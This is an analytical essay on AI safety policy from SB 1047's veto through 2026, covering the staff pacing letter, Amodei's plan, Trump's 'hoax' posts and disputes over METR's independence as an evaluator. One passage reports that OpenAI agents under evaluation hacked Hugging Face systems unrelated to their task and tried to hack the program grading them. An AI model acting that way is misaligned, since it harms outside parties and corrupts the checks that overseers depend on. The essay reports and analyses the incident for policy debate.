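The strictest provision banned the release of any covered model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The developer would first judge the risk, and a court might later disagree. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the penalty for a first violation would be at most $10 million, though a court could also award damages.

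The bill combined disclosure, incident reporting and testing with a ban for extreme cases. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called it a "light-touch bill that's not going to in any way impede innovation". The claim about innovation was an exaggeration, because audits and tests cost money and the ban would impede some innovation if it ever stopped a release.

### Which objections were accurate?

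The text of SB 1047 changed several times, so some objections that were fair in spring were wrong by the end of August. The best guide to the dispute midway through is a June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), which supports the bill but quotes its opponents at length and concedes several points to them.

The California Chamber of Commerce said that the bill put developers in a catch-22. An early draft exempted developers from most duties if they showed that a model had no dangerous abilities, but they had to show this before training, when there was no model to examine. The committee agreed that this made no sense and removed the exemption. The Chamber had also claimed that the rule "illogically prevents" developers "from training frontier models altogether", but a developer who didn't qualify for the exemption could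 still train the model and carry out the ordinary duties.

Opponents also warned that developers would have to build a kill switch into open models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer can't turn off a copy on a stranger's computer, so this requirement would have made open release impossible. The early draft contained an exception, but it was so convoluted that the Chamber had reason to complain. The final bill resolved the problem by limiting the requirement to models and copies that the developer controls.

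The committee flatly denied the complaint that the bill would create a licensing system. Yet its own June amendments would have required a developer, from 2028, to obtain a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a covered model. This requirement would have worked like a licence, although a private auditor would have issued the certificate. The final bill made the audit annual and the statement of compliance due after release, so a developer would not have needed anyone's approval to release a model.

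The bill's safety standard also became weaker. In an early version analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a developer seeking an exemption had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous ability. The June version required "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a dangerous model, and the final bill required "reasonable care". *Guide to SB 1047*, a defence of the bill by the blogger thezvi, points out that reasonable care is the default standard in common law and doesn't oblige anyone to prove a model safe or to prevent every harm. However, a company still couldn't know in advance what a jury would consider reasonable for such a new technology.

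The amendments never resolved one serious objection, that developers of open models would be partly responsible for what other people did with those models. The Assembly committee doubted that a developer could carry this responsibility. It noted that OpenAI's models start to behave differently after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads), whereas GPT-4 had trained on 13 trillion tokens, according to a leaked specification. Fine-tuning on about one 65-millionth as much text as the original training could therefore change a model's behaviour. Under the June draft, however, the first developer stayed responsible until someone had added nearly a third of the computing power that made a model covered. The committee's remedy was to let officials revise that threshold from 2027.

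The final wording left the scope of this responsibility unclear. A lightly fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative of the original model only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the wording excluded the cheap modifications that people make most often, which was probably a mistake. Developers still had to explain in their safety plans how their tests dealt with later modifications of any kind.

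Small companies had less to fear from the bill than many of them thought, because hardly any startup spends $100 million on training one model. Their better argument was that many startups build on open models from large companies such as Meta, and those companies might stop giving their models away if they feared being sued. That worry was reasonable, though nobody could tell from the bill how Meta would respond.

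OpenAI opposed the bill in August, arguing that Congress should set such rules. Altman had asked for federal regulation in his testimony, so this does not strictly contradict it. But he had also suggested licensing, and the bill his company now opposed had no licensing requirement.

### The governor's veto

Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He rebutted it in his veto message, calling it "well-intentioned" and giving reasons that others can examine. First, he argued that a smaller, specialised model might be as dangerous as a huge one, so a law based on size could give the public a "false sense of security" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Second, he made Montgomery's argument from 2023, objecting that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting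 or handled sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. He also wanted a rule based on an empirical study of where AI was heading.

The first reason is factually sound, and the Assembly committee had said much the same. It expected that some models above 10^26 operations might be harmless and that a model with a tenth of that might one day be dangerous. But this is a reason to add rules for small models, and it doesn't explain why the public would be safer with no such rule for large ones. The second reason misdescribes the bill, which concerned whether a model was safe to release and didn't set standards for each of its functions.

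In *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi reprinted Newsom's veto message with angry comments. He could find only one person who believed even part of Newsom's explanation, and he suspected that the real causes were lobbying, fear for the industry and Newsom's hopes of becoming president. Thezvi's other arguments were stronger than these guesses about motive. He pointed out that Newsom had earlier worried that the bill would have a chilling effect on small developers, but now complained that it left them out. Thezvi also argued that rules for particular uses come too late for a general-purpose model, because once people can download it, they can use it for anything.

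Newsom still supported some AI regulation. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and that California might have to act without Congress. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) lists 17 AI bills he had signed in the previous 30 days, on subjects such as deepfakes, watermarks and health insurers' use of AI. One ordered a study of AI threats to critical infrastructure, including threats that could cause mass casualties. Wiener replied in a California State Senate press release that the veto left everyone less safe, but that the debate had forced the major laboratories to be specific about their protections.

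Newsom's actions after the veto are better evidence of his reasons than speculation. He appointed a group of experts, whose report the Office of the Governor of California (2025) released in June 2025. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills, which requires developers of frontier models to be more open about safety. This supports his claim that he wanted some kind of rule, but it counts against his complaint that SB 1047 left out small models, because SB 53 leaves them out too. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had narrowed SB 53 by adding a revenue threshold to protect startups. The committee also noted that SB 53 would only require a developer to disclose whether it could shut a model down, whereas SB 1047 would have required it to have that ability. Newsom evidently objected more to how much SB 1047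 demanded of developers than to its focus on large ones.

### Washington, Paris and London in 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation is in section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, which cancelled a long list of Biden's measures (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). Three days later, Trump signed his own AI order, whose title referred to "removing barriers" to American leadership. In it, he told officials to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an action plan (Federal Register, 2025).

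Vice President JD Vance spoke in Paris in February at the successor to the Bletchley summit, which the French hosts had named the AI Action Summit. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future, though he conceded that some safety concerns remained. He also warned that when a large established company asks for safety rules, governments should check whether the rules would protect the public or the company. This was a charge of regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the firms it is meant to restrain, and Altman had invited it by asking for licences in 2023. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration.

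Days later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with freedom of speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said that for too long people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Yet the renamed centre was still supposed to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with making biological and chemical weapons. Both countries dropped "safety" from the name but kept much of the testing, which suggests that the word had become more of a political problem than the testing itself.

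Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a hearing on how to win the AI race. He called a system of government approval before release "disastrous" and asked for regulation that would not slow his company down.

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July, three weeks after the Senate had removed a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Eguiluz and colleagues quote its warning against "smothering" AI in bureaucracy "at this early stage" and its call for "removing red tape and onerous regulation". Biden's order had opened by describing AI's promise and peril, while the new plan described regulation itself as a danger. But the plan also kept part of the safety agenda, mostly measures that would not delay developers. It recommended that the government evaluate frontier models for national security risks, screen orders for synthetic DNA and fund interpretability research.

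### Why the change happened

A change of government explains most of what happened in Washington. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's order, which it called dangerous, and Trump cancelled the order together with dozens of measures unrelated to AI. But party politics can't explain the veto in California, where a Democratic governor rejected a fellow Democrat's bill five weeks before the presidential election. Party politics explains the change in Britain even less well, since the Conservatives founded the safety institute and Labour renamed it after winning the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the most powerful models.

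Rivalry between countries is a better explanation for Britain, which wanted AI investment and good relations with Washington. The new name came three days after Vance's speech, which suggests a link, although ministers may have planned it earlier. In the United States, politicians often point to DeepSeek's success in January 2025. The Chinese company released its model the same day Trump revoked Biden's order, so the model can't have caused the revocation, but it may well have influenced the hearing in May, where China was a constant theme.

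The evidence that lobbying drove this change starts earlier. Transformer cites a *Politico* report that companies were spending "tens of millions of dollars" to block strict rules and turn legislators' attention to China, and counts thirty lobbyists working on AI for Meta alone. In Europe, two-thirds of European Parliament members' meetings about AI in 2023 were with industry. OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act while publicly asking for regulation, so the company may have changed its mind less between 2023 and 2025 than Altman's speeches suggest.

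These figures measure lobbying effort, but its effect is harder to show. The essay quotes Senator Todd Young, who said that the more people learned about some AI models, the more comfortable they were with the steps the government had already taken. It attributes this learning to private meetings with lobbyists, but it doesn't show that Young would have thought otherwise without them. The industry also lost some fights. The European Union passed its act, and California's legislature passed SB 1047 over the objections of the main trade associations. Lobbying probably mattered most at the end of the process in California, when the decision was the governor's alone and the industry could concentrate on him.

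Hype doesn't fully explain the turn against safety rules, because it was intense in 2023 too. At Altman's first Senate hearing, in May 2023, senators spoke of both curing cancer and mass unemployment, and their high expectations made them want to act. Afterwards, more money and competition came to depend on those expectations. At the time of the hearing, OpenAI had the leading model, and Altman testified that the company had spent more than six months testing it before release. A testing rule would have required little that OpenAI wasn't already doing, and a licensing requirement might have held back its competitors. By 2025 OpenAI had several close rivals and enormous plans for data centres, so a six-month delay would have hurt it far more.

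Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, blames the safety advocates. In Techdirt's *2024*, a review of that year, she describes a cycle in which campaigners frighten people, use the fear to demand strict rules, and leave the politicians who listened regretting it. Her many examples of strict demands include one group's call for a twenty-year pause. The Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored Wiener's bill, SB 1047, had earlier proposed banning open models whose training used more than 10^23 operations. That ban would have covered Llama 2, a Meta model already in use without catastrophe. Opponents who knew this had some reason to doubt that the bill's sponsors would stop there.

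Her account of the regret is weaker. She quotes Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the European Union's AI Act, as saying the regulatory bar was perhaps too high. But most of the act concerns ordinary uses of AI, such as hiring and credit, and campaigners worried about extinction had little to do with those parts. She also treats Newsom's veto as a rejection of alarmism, though he agreed with Wiener that the state should act before a catastrophe.

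Overreach does not seem to fully explain the backlash, because politicians rejected light rules as well as heavy ones. In California, SB 53 dropped the ban on dangerous releases and kept the lighter requirement to publish safety plans. But in Washington, Trump cancelled a duty to report test results, which was about the lightest rule anyone had imposed on the developers of frontier models.

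## What happened when warnings came from inside the AI companies in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, the most prominent warnings about AI came from people who were building it. Opponents could no longer say that those afraid of frontier models had never worked on one. But employees and executives have shares, careers and rivals, which gave opponents new reasons to question their motives.

### The attack on Hugging Face and the staff letter

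In mid-July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, announced that someone had broken into its data processing systems. It suspected an AI agent, a model that takes a series of actions on its own to complete a task. On 21 July OpenAI admitted that the agent was one of its own. CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack* quotes Sam Altman as saying there had been "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models".

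Dario Amodei of Anthropic later described the attack in more detail. A swarm of agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm also tried to hack the program grading its performance. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small.

Two days after OpenAI's admission, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) raised both possibilities. OpenAI had a reason to play down a failure of its security, but it might also have enjoyed advertising how powerful its models were. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion first, so OpenAI can't have invented the attack for publicity unless Hugging Face colluded. That doesn't settle how much damage a more capable swarm could do.

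On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories that day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier AI development so that safety work can keep up. The signatories thought that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody had a way to slow everyone down together. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop one.

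The signatories wanted the option of slowing down but did not ask anyone to use it yet. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story on the website of ABC7 Los Angeles, said they had urged the government to slow AI development. Some signatories did go that far in personal comments beneath the letter, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". But an opponent who attacked the letter itself as a demand for an immediate slowdown was misreading it. A better objection is that a government with the tools to slow AI would be tempted to use them, though this needs evidence, as does the claim that disclosure laws grow into licensing systems.

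### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X on 8 September that he had resigned from Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage in training a model, and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He also worried that people were underestimating what AI could do, according to an Associated Press story carried by MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

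*I Agree With Jacob* (blogger paddo, 2026) reported that Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, while a similar warning from Jan Leike, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, had reached 6 million. It attributes the difference to the replies from Coxon's former colleagues. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research (making AI systems behave as people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Hubinger had also said Anthropic had no plan yet. Two more Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

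The replies may well have spread the thread, but press coverage also helped. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive story quoting Coxon 18 minutes before he posted, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Sceptics took this as a sign of a coordinated campaign, but planning the publicity doesn't make the accusation false. Paddo attributes the timing to an ordinary press embargo, which seems right, since people who resign in protest usually want an audience.

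Coxon had claimed that executives "express fear privately" while choosing calmer words for the press. The replies support this claim by showing that some senior staff did hold these fears, but they are much weaker evidence that the fears are justified. Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate, and colleagues who talk every day may arrive at similar estimates without independent reasons for them.

Critics also pointed out that Coxon had joined Anthropic only in July, so he had at most ten weeks' direct experience of the company. That is a fair reason to give his account of Anthropic less weight than his account of OpenAI. A financial motive is harder to argue, because Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that Coxon left two months before he would have gained the right to his stock options.

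### Amodei's plan

On Saturday 12 September the head of Anthropic also gave a warning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", citing AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This prediction is easier to check than most about AI because it has a time limit. Nobody can call it wrong before September 2027, and even then the absence of an attack wouldn't settle whether a swarm could have carried one out.

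His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the same continuing access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once. Amodei gave METR, a non-profit that had investigated the Hugging Face attack, as an example of a suitable evaluator.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
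3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that both sides comply.

The first step would not delay anything by itself, although evaluators might find problems that would. The second could delay a great deal, depending on the limits.

Amodei told CNN the next day that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed with him. But Coxon had written that the remedy might include a temporary ban on improving what models can do, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Amodei argued that a slowdown made more sense than it had in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in an open letter. Researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weaker ones of that time, he said, but current models are well worth studying, so an extra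 year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good reason for a delay, but a temporary ban would also give researchers that time, so it doesn't explain why Amodei preferred a slowdown to a ban.

Altman supported him that weekend, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Sixteen months earlier he had asked senators for regulation that would not slow his company down. The two positions are more compatible than they look, because he now wanted the government's help with international coordination, which he could support while still opposing a licensing law at home.

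### The "hoax" posts

President Trump replied on Monday 14 September. Reese (2026), a hostile commentator, timed Trump's first post at 9:58 a.m. and counted seven posts about AI over almost ten hours. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes several of them. Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world or destroy humanity "a HOAX". He wrote that there was a conspiracy against AI and data centres, and that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The title of Stan's *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (2026) quotes another of the posts.

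The same day, Trump called Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, during Huang's on-stage interview at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump assured the audience that "the robots will not be taking over". Huang agreed that the alarm was excessive. Nvidia could lose a lot of money in a slowdown because it sells the chips that AI companies use, but that doesn't determine whether Huang is right.

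Trump was repeating a theory that his allies in Silicon Valley already held. In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) reports that David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. After Coxon's resignation, Sacks and the other hosts of the *All-In* podcast suggested that the outcry was a "psyop", or psychological operation. They linked it to the election season and to the growing threat from open-source AI, presumably to companies that sell access to closed models.

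Trump's posts are hard to reconcile with each other and with his government's actions. He boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, and the government had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. In June he had signed an executive order creating a framework for officials to spend up to a month examining the most advanced systems for national security risks before release. A person can consistently believe that AI will help hackers but never take over the world, but the threat from hackers is still a reason to want controls on AI beyond a clever president.

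### Testing the accusations

The posts and the theories around them contain several arguments, and some of them make claims that evidence could support or refute.

Trump wrote that "the only one that is happy about it is China". This is partly a claim that a slowdown would help China catch up, which depends on the proposal. A limit that bound only American companies might well help China. But the staff letter asked for an international effort, and the last step of Amodei's plan was an agreement with authoritarian governments, so neither proposed that America should slow down alone for good. Officials could test China's interest by offering to accept the same limits. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said that same week that there was an opening for safety talks with Beijing. If China refused limits it could verify, the argument that a slowdown would help it catch up would be much stronger.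 Trump's remark also insinuates that people who ask for caution are serving China. That would require evidence of payments or instructions, since a country can benefit from something it had no part in.

The claim of a partisan plot is also partly testable. Researchers could look up the political donations of the people who signed the staff letter, or find out who advised Coxon. Some of the people involved don't fit the theory. Elon Musk, a major donor to Trump's 2024 campaign, responded favourably to Amodei's plan, and the Republican senator Ted Cruz called Coxon's thread "scary as hell". The 2026 midterms can't explain warnings that began years earlier, though they might explain why some politicians repeated them. The signatories' politics also wouldn't change the fact that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

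Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Companies do sometimes ask for rules that restrict them. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, supported the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco, and its competitors complained that limits on advertising would protect the market leader. An AI company might support a rule because the rule would hurt its rivals more. It might also sincerely think that its product is dangerous and want to slow down, but only if its rivals do too. A rule that bound every company would make that possible.

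A White House official put Trump's question more sharply in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), saying that if the companies think the situation is so dire, "they have every right, reason and ability to throttle their models". A company that slows down alone may lose customers without making the world much safer, so refusing to do so doesn't prove that its fears are fake. But the challenge is fair for measures that would do little harm to a company's business, and for a company with a comfortable lead. Anthropic did act alone in accepting outside evaluators, and in November it delayed training its next model.

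Critics with no interest in speeding up AI made the self-interest argument more carefully. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make serious harm more likely, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion market. A company in that position gains if all the companies slow down and keep their current ranking. One way to test Anthropic's sincerity is to see whether it would support a rule that restricted the leading company more than the companies behind it.

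Karpf's worry and Trump's question conflict. Rules that would bankrupt the companies can't also be a scheme to enrich them, unless the rules ruin the small companies and spare the large ones.

### METR and its donors

Amodei's mention of METR made the small research organisation a target. The most elaborate accusation came from Kevin Bass (2026), who posted on X what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances on the same day as the "hoax" posts. According to Bass, the billionaire Dustin Moskovitz put Anthropic shares into a foundation, Good Ventures, and their value rose from $500 million early in 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about sixteen months later. Bass says Good Ventures is the main funder of a network that includes METR and the Tarbell Center, which supports AI journalism. He concludes that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" and that the network sells both the fear of AI and the cure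 for it.

This accusation is the easiest to check because American foundations have to publish their grants. METR has said that it takes no money from frontier AI companies. If that is true, the remark about the payroll is literally false, but it doesn't answer the whole argument, because METR's donors could still own shares in those companies. The remaining questions are what share of METR's budget comes from donors who own Anthropic stock and whether METR could survive without them.

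Both a mild assessment from METR and a frightening one would confirm Bass's theory, and no grant record can fix that problem. He says that METR can't risk disrupting Anthropic's growth, which would make it lenient, and also that it profits from public fear, which would make it alarmist. He could make the theory testable by predicting that METR will describe Anthropic's models as very powerful but its safeguards as good, and will judge other companies' safeguards more harshly. Someone with no connection to these donors could then repeat METR's assessments and compare the results.

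Other attacks relied mostly on labels. Gunther Eagleman (2026), in *The New York Post just named the group Silicon Valley wants*, called METR a "far-left Effective Altruism outfit" and said that its staff included Amodei's former housemate and the housemate's wife. Five days later, Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compared safety evaluators to the people who had worked against disinformation on social media, whom it called a censorship industry. It objected that METR's chief executive had advocated open borders and that METR worked with the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that gets more than half its funding from the federal government. Someone's views on immigration don't affect whether they can tell if a model will attack another company's servers. But the Foundation was right that some people wanted to make embedded evaluators compulsory, since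 Amodei had called on governments to require them at other frontier companies. It is reasonable to ask who would choose the evaluators and what powers they would have.

The housemate is more relevant than the open borders, because auditors aren't supposed to be close to the people they audit. The blogger SE Gyges (2026) made this case in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* without treating safety itself as a fraud. He quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts staff of those companies. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. He added that METR had too few staff for the job and that Anthropic could revoke its access at any time.

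Gyges's point about authority is the strongest, because it would apply even if METR's staff had no personal ties to Anthropic. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank supervisor has legal powers and the bank can't make them leave. If Gyges is right, the remedy is a law giving evaluators a right of access, along with rules on conflicts of interest. Some opponents instead used METR's weaknesses to argue against all oversight.

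OpenAI's case raised similar questions. According to Curi, one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Safety officials and the companies say the field has always been small and former employees of AI companies are well suited to testing models. This is probably true and explains why the ties exist, but it doesn't make them harmless.

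### Who was behind the backlash?

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) looked for an organised network behind the attacks on the warnings, much as Sacks and Bass had looked for one behind the warnings themselves. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts promoting the backlash. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", connecting AI safety with the "woke left", and criticising METR. Versions of these arguments had long existed, but each became much more common just after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay.

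Johnston found that much of the activity came from overlapping groups of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry or political operatives working for them. He names the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Leading the Future, a political group the firm helps fund. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism".

He also found critics with no known ties to the industry, including Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the Health Ranger. Both posted a lot. A few critics were on the left, including Jim Stewartson, who regards fear of AI as industry hype.

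Johnston's analysis is useful for showing who said what, but it can't show how typical these views were. He chose accounts because they promoted the backlash, so they would be expected to post a lot of it. The industry ties he found among them can't be used to estimate what share of all critics had such ties. He also used AI tools to find the accounts, which may have introduced mistakes, and a second researcher would need to check a sample of the posts by hand. The categories are debatable too, since one of the nine lines of attack was that existing liability law can serve the purpose of new regulation, which is a policy argument and may be a good one.

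The spikes also don't prove coordination. When a thread gets more than 170 million views, people who have never spoken to each other will respond to it at the same time. Johnston could compare the spikes with the rise in posts that supported Coxon, or in posts about AI generally. Better evidence would be a shared briefing document, payments to the people posting, or unusual phrases that many accounts used within minutes of each other. The same tests apply to the claim that Coxon's supporters ran a psyop.

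Johnston also has a side in the dispute, as the founder of the Midas Project, a non-profit that campaigns to hold AI companies to their safety promises. He acknowledges that well-funded groups are also spreading warnings about AI, and says that the accusation of running a messaging campaign applies equally to the accusers. That is a fair reply to people who treat organised messaging as proof of dishonesty, but it doesn't answer Gyges's objections to METR, which would be just as sound if an industry lobbyist had paid for them.

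### From the White House accord to December

On 29 September, two weeks after the "hoax" posts, Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House, where they signed an agreement on what he called super intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

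The accord included a promise to work with independent auditors or evaluators, which was close to the first step of Amodei's plan. Trump had therefore accepted part of a proposal from the people he had just accused of spreading a hoax. He may have changed his mind, or objected only to compulsory rules and to slowing down. The second explanation fits his government's preference for letting the industry police itself. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety organisation, had already told Curi that public transparency shouldn't depend on the companies' goodwill. A company that breaks a voluntary promise may damage its reputation, but no regulator can fine it for that.

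On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Adding evaluators from outside METR's social circle partly meets Gyges's objection about independence, but not his objection about authority, because Anthropic still chose them itself.

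On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) moved from voluntary steps to principles for legislation. One was a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. This rule would be much more restrictive than outside evaluation, and an opponent could fairly say it was meant to slow progress, since Amodei said so himself. The remaining dispute would be whether the reason for the limit was good enough.

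METR had by then found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It also estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that using AI in research accounted for most of the acceleration. These findings support the first of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down, but the published report left out information that Anthropic considered confidential. Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British House of Commons, wrote to the company to ask why.

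Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. The company refused to give the committee the full text, and White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". This is a serious reason for secrecy, since publishing ways to speed up AI development would work against efforts to slow it down. But it leaves legislators relying on an evaluator Anthropic chose and a text it redacted. Britain's AI Security Institute already works with Anthropic on the safety of its models, and it could read the full report in confidence and tell the committee whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions.

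## When are objections to AI safety rules sound?

Amodei's November essay gave opponents a specific proposal to argue with. The law he proposed would require outside evaluators and limit how fast AI may improve AI. Frontier companies would also have to assess the risks of each new model and submit it to government or licensed testers, and the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Before the essay, the two sides had often argued about different things. Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing meant. Opponents could therefore accuse its supporters of positions they didn't hold, and supporters could promise benefits that would never arrive.

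The serious objections to such a law predate the proposal. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made most of them in July 2023, when licensing was a popular idea.

### Rules written too early

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argued that nobody will understand the effects of advanced AI until someone builds it. A rule written before then may target the wrong thing and be impossible to undo. He thought safety standards for models were this kind of mistake. He argued that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, harms nobody until someone uses it, and that its maker can't guarantee that nobody will misuse it. Howard would instead regulate risky uses, such as medicine. He would also make companies disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and protect obvious targets such as laboratory equipment that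 prints DNA.

The attack on Hugging Face is a problem for this argument because OpenAI's agents attacked another company during an internal evaluation, with no customer involved. Howard could reply that an evaluation is a use, but then developers' own use of their models needs a rule, which a law about hospitals or banks wouldn't provide. Waiting also has a drawback, as the Collingridge dilemma implies. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, note that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely.

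Some critics have said that rules are premature because AI progress is slowing, but later evidence suggests that it has sped up. An article in City Journal, a magazine published by the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, made this argument and claimed that safety campaigners were regulating science fiction. METR found that progress at Anthropic had probably sped up, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a graph showing a similar acceleration. Howard's argument doesn't depend on a slowdown. If anything, fast progress makes the effects of AI harder to foresee.

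Most of the better critics accept some rules. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls for light-touch regulation that addresses the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. Much of the dispute is therefore about which companies a rule should cover and what it should require them to do.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

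Howard's preference for regulating uses sounds like the cautious choice. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, used game theory to show how it can make products less safe than no rule would. In their simplest model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI and an application company adapts it for a purpose such as medical screening. Events happen in this order:

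1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one company or both.
2. The companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer pays to bring the AI up to some level of safety.
4. The application company sees that level, then either pays to raise it further or abandons the project, in which case neither company earns anything.
5. The product goes on sale and brings in more revenue if it is safer.

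Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so every further improvement costs more than the last. If the developer brings safety to *x*, the application company brings it to *y*, and they split the revenue equally, the developer's profit is *y*/2 − *x*² and the application company's is *y*/2 − (*y* − *x*)². The formulas then give these results:

| Rule | Safety added by developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Application company's profit |
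|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
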